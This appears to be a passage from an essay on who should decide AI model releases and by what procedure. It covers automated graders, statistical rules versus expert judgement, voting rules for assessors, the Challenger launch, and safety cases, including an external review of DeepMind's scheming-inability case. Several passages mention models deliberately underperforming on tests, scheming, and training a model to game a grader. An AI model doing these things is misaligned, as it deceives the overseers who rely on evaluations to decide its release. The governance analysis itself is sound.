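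| Novelty | Weak at inventing tests and adapting to new definitions of harm | Better at noticing what nobody was looking for |
| Manipulation | A trick that fools one copy will probably fool the others | Money, pressure and tiredness can affect judgement |
| Accountability | None | Can explain a decision and lose a job over it |

Automated evaluators work best on large, repetitive tasks. Anthropic spent more than an afternoon building one evaluation by hand and later recreated it with Petri in about 15 minutes. That speed lets testers re-run a set of scenarios whenever a developer changes a model, which no panel of experts could do every week. But the computing can be expensive, as it was for METR and Redwood in the Hugging Face investigation.

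Consistency is a limited advantage, because a consistent grader can still be wrong every time. Consistency also varies by model. When Gupta and colleagues had graders score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal.

Automated evaluators perform less well with anything new. According to Anthropic, the models available in 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so people had to supply the ideas. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios to the original 111. This widens the search, but a danger that nobody has imagined may still be missing from all of them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 automated graders and found that they rarely changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from what they had learned in training.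 If citizens or legislators chose an unusual standard, a grader might therefore keep applying its old one.

Attackers and developers can exploit a grader's systematic errors, sometimes unintentionally. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that makes 100 separate attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so it can look effective when it has achieved nothing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that attacks relying on repeated attempts benefited from graders' mistakes. Across the study, several older safety graders did little better than chance at recognising harmful responses, but the sample was unusually hard because another grader had already flagged every response in it.

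Grading errors that make a model look safe matter more to a release decision than other errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier research in which an apology at the start of a response shifted graders' preferences by up to 98%. A developer that trained its model to score well with such a grader could make it apologise more without making it safer.

Testers can safely use automated evaluators to run fixed tests, do the first reading of large numbers of transcripts and produce variations on a scenario. People should choose what to look for, define harm, test the graders and examine any result that could change the decision. For the most serious dangers, people should also run their own attacks and, where possible, controlled trials, because a grader's favourable score is weak evidence that a model would be no help to a determined person.

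This division will change as models improve. Many of the results above come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer graders may well make fewer mistakes. But the remaining mistakes may not be easier to catch, since the most accurate graders that Hossain and colleagues tested had the most in common.

Automated graders couldn't take responsibility for a release even if they improved. If a company wrote software that released any model with a low enough score, its managers would still have chosen the grader, the wording and the pass mark, and accepted the risk that the grader was wrong. A court can't make a grader pay damages, and voters can't remove it. A person or institution that can be held responsible for harm therefore has to make the final decision, and needs to know how often the grader misses the kind of danger in question.

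## Does it matter more who decides or what procedure they follow?

An accountable decision-maker can still decide badly. Some reformers therefore want decision-makers who are more expert, more independent or more representative of the public. Others put more trust in procedure, meaning the rules about what evidence to examine, who has to prove what, how many people must agree and what happens afterwards. Changing the procedure can change what the same people decide, and better people can make fewer mistakes of every kind. But a procedure gives little protection if the people it restrains can waive it.

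### Why a fixed rule can beat an expert

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared professionals who weighed evidence in their heads with fixed formulas that combined it mechanically, for predictions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas almost always predicted at least as well in the few studies then available. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later studies had "tended overwhelmingly" to agree.

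William Grove and colleagues combined 136 of these studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and professionals in 6–16%. In the rest, they did about equally well.

Procedure matters partly because people judge the same facts differently. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that asked several underwriters to price the same cases. Two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55%, about five times as much as most of the company's executives expected. If safety reviewers vary as much, a model's release could depend on who reviews it. A fixed rule removes that variation and lets a developer know in advance what it has to achieve.

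Rules do less well in some fields. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgement. No rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients than doctors did. The studies tested rules on their own, so doctors who used them as an aid might have done better than either rules or doctors alone.

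### Exceptions and new cases

The argument for choosing the right people is that someone has to write the rules, interpret them and decide when they no longer work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their own policies, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI considered its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting all of it.

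New cases can also fall outside the rules. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts each week that a certain professor will go to the cinema, and is usually right. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case like this from the same year. A few employees were using a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The model failed in ways the existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. If the company had relied only on those tests, it would have had no reason to stop. It then used the failures to build new tests and better monitoring before it restored limited access.

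However, people tend to find too many exceptions. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that professionals who may override a formula often do so when they shouldn't. A company under pressure to release a model has an extra reason to call a bad test result exceptional. One solution is to let staff block a model that passes the tests but not release one that fails them.

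### Rules for harms that have never happened

The researchers in Grove's 136 studies could check the predictions because they knew what had happened to each person. Nobody can test whether a formula predicts catastrophe from a frontier release better than a careful person does, because that would require records of many releases, including some that led to catastrophe, and no such records exist.

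A formula can work without much data on outcomes. Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that adding up the relevant factors with equal weights often beat expert judgement. But people still had to choose the factors, and Dawes could check the results. A rule for AI might count several measures of hacking ability and leave out the one that turned out to matter.

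The research on formulas therefore supports fixed rules most strongly for the parts of a release decision that recur and can be checked, such as how often a model refuses forbidden requests. It gives much weaker support for letting a formula decide whether to accept a small risk of disaster. A rule would still make those decisions more consistent, but it could repeat the same mistake with every model.

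### Five assessors and a voting rule

Suppose five assessors independently examine a model before its release. Each recognises a dangerous model 70% of the time and objects to it, but also wrongly objects to a safe one 20% of the time. If blocking the release takes a majority, a dangerous model passes when no more than two of them object. The chance of that is

0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 0.16

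The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two objections. The same method gives the results for other voting rules.

| Objections needed to block | Dangerous model passes | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 67% |
| Two | 3% | 26% |
| Three (majority) | 16% | 6% |
| Four | 47% | 0.7% |
| Five | 83% | 0.03% |
| Three, with better assessors | 2.7% | 0.9% |

With the original five assessors, changing the number of objections required reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The better assessors in the last row recognise a dangerous model 85% of the time and wrongly object to a safe one 10% of the time. Under majority rule, they make both errors less often than the original five.

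The best voting rule depends on how bad each error is. If one model in ten is dangerous, then for every 100 models assessed, majority rule would release about 1.6 dangerous ones and block five safe ones. Letting any one assessor block a model would release almost no dangerous ones but block about 60 safe ones. The stricter rule is better only if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 34 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That ratio is easy to believe for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, but less so for one that writes slightly better fraudulent emails.

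The results also depend on the assessors making independent mistakes. If all five always err together, a dangerous model passes 30% of the time and a safe one is blocked 20% of the time, as with one assessor. Something close to this could happen if all five relied on the developer's tests and the model deliberately underperformed on them.

### Who had to prove what before the Challenger launch

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Its effect was especially clear the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the accident, took testimony from the people who had argued about whether to launch.

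Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, sealed their joints with rubber O-rings. Its engineers feared that cold would harden the rings and make them seal too slowly. On the coldest previous shuttle launch, with the rings at about 53°F (12°C), hot gas had leaked past some of them. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F (−3°C). Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

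The engineers couldn't put a number on the danger, and someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's managers and engineers then talked privately. The managers heard that deliberately damaged rings had still sealed in tests, which gave them some reason to reconsider, but no engineer spoke in favour of launching. A senior manager asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then decided to support the launch.

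Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove the opposite. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said, and nobody else could have either. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, noted that five of the seals did not fail even on the fatal flight, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

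Lund changed his recommendation within an evening after hearing little new evidence, which is good reason to think that procedure matters. But pressure from NASA and his own managers may have influenced him as much as the reversed burden of proof. The burden of proof could also decide whether an AI model is released if its tests were inconclusive.

Challenger also shows how people can make a procedure useless. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had imposed a restriction on launches after a ring failed in 1985, then waived it for six flights in a row. NASA completed every stage of its formal review before the Challenger launch, but the paperwork didn't mention the ring problem. The senior officials responsible for the launch didn't know about the waivers or the engineers' continuing objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they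 had known all the facts.

The Presidential Commission on the Challenger accident found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault in the shuttle's booster joint, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. An extra review meeting would have changed little if the same managers had still controlled what information reached the reviewers.

### Missing evidence, vetoes and appeals

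A default rule determines what happens when evidence is missing. Suppose one of the original five assessors runs out of time and doesn't vote. If blocking still takes three objections, a dangerous model now passes 35% of the time. If the rules count the missing vote as an objection, a dangerous model passes 8% of the time, but the panel blocks a safe model 18% of the time. OpenAI already pauses work by default after its most serious internal alerts. A similar default for releases would give a developer a reason to allow assessors enough time.

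A veto lets one person or body block a release alone, which makes them the obvious target for pressure. Thiokol had something close to a veto over the Challenger launch, because NASA's George Hardy had said he would not launch against the contractor's recommendation. He therefore needed Thiokol to reverse its recommendation, and it did. Whoever holds a veto over AI releases needs protection from losing a job, a contract or future access for using it.

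Recorded dissent can help even if it doesn't stop a release. In the example with five assessors, suppose again that one model in ten is dangerous. If nobody objects to a model, the chance that it is dangerous is less than 0.1%. If two assessors object and are outvoted, the chance is about 7%, roughly 80 times as high. A chief executive who learns only that the panel approved a model can't tell which of these risks it carries. OpenAI's published framework has no rule about recording dissent, so its chief executive could be in that position.

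Published reasons let outsiders check whether a decision-maker applied the same standard to similar models. They also help a developer fix the right problem after a refusal.

Appeals can correct mistakes, but their effect depends on who can bring them. Most proposals for AI let a company challenge a refusal but let nobody challenge an approval. If a second panel of five equally good, independent assessors made the final decision on every model the first panel had blocked, the chance of blocking a safe model would fall from 6% to 0.3%, but the chance of approving a dangerous one would rise from 16% to 30%. A court that only checked for clear errors would have a smaller effect. Letting an independent body challenge approvals as well would make the process less one-sided but add delay.

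### Safety cases and who reviews them

A safety case is a structured argument that a developer can write to show that a system is safe enough. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "this model can't cause severe harm when our employees use it", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with reasons and evidence. A reviewer then looks for defeaters, doubts that could make part of the argument fail. The developer has the burden of proof, but the reviewer needs judgement to decide whether the argument is good enough.

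The method comes from other dangerous industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument:

1. The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
2. Controls around the model would prevent one.
3. The model is trustworthy, even though it could cause a catastrophe.
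4. For much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would argue that the models of that time were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, and would rely on safeguards or the model's own behaviour once models became much more dangerous. OpenAI can no longer argue that GPT-6 Astra lacks dangerous hacking abilities, since it has classed them as Critical. It has to show that its safeguards work and that the model behaves safely, which is harder to establish with a single test score than a lack of capability.

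Experts disagree about how rigid the method should be. Clymer and colleagues suggest turning arguments into hard standards, which would make reviewers' decisions more predictable. Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases exist so that developers can justify safety in a specific setting and revise the argument as the system changes. A regulator could combine the two approaches by fixing the questions that every case must answer and letting developers argue for different answers.

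A developer can also write a safety case after deciding to release a model. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document serves only to approve that decision. They think too much work on AI safety cases focuses on deployment, whereas an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. On this view, someone should review the safety case while the developer can still change how it trains the model.

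### What six reviewers found in Google DeepMind's case

An outside reviewer can find problems even with little help from the developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that to do so, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests had found these abilities lacking.

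The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the safety case for three months. They first worked separately, then compared their concerns. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

Some of the gaps the reviewers found were basic. The published case didn't define "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition. "Internal deployment" could have meant use by a small team or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the case had informed the decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise, which makes a harsh assessment less damning.

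The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither incident required concealment. Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. It shows that ordinary controls can fail, though not that a model could easily exploit them on purpose.

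The test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked the abilities those tests measured. They only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked them in practical use, partly because Google had not ruled out that the model had underperformed on purpose. A decision-maker who saw only the low scores could easily have missed this difference.

Bloomfield helped develop the review method, so he had an interest in showing that it worked, but readers can check many of the gaps in the published case. One round of comments took about four person-months. Six people working full-time could have done this in about three weeks, but would then have needed more time to discuss Google's reply.

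OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run, and calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover this type of training but not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's judgements about whether protections are sufficient. If outsiders can't read the cases, they can't tell whether OpenAI has answered the kinds of objections Barrett and colleagues raised.

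### Would other people or other rules have changed the outcome?

Other people might have decided differently about Fable 5. The government's own testers at CAISI might have left it on sale. According to Anthropic, they thought well of its safeguards. But CAISI was in a weak position. Hyperdimensional writes that officials had fired CAISI's new head, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the hiring. The remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the preceding crisis.

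Different rules probably wouldn't have prevented the first suspension of Fable 5, though a duty to justify the suspension within days could have narrowed it or ended it sooner. The government couldn't have solved the problem with rules alone, because it would have needed more technical experts to write a useful standard in advance.

OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that it matters who decides, because neither of the company's capability thresholds required it. Researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Sam Altman described the cancellation as "normal course". A chief executive less willing to listen could probably have released the model.

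A rule that no new model may behave worse than its predecessor would also have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, even if a competitor had been ahead. But a broader rule against getting worse on any safety measure would have blocked the first Astra too, because it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone would still have had to choose which measures counted.

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that procedure matters more, because some of the same audit firms reported pollution more honestly under the new rules. Under the old rules, replacing them with more honest firms might have achieved little, because factories could have hired someone more lenient.

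The factories in Gujarat couldn't rewrite or waive the new rules, but AI companies can do both with their own policies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could make it harder for one company to weaken its rules alone, but not for all three to weaken them together. For frontier AI, who can change the rules may therefore matter more than who applies them to each model.
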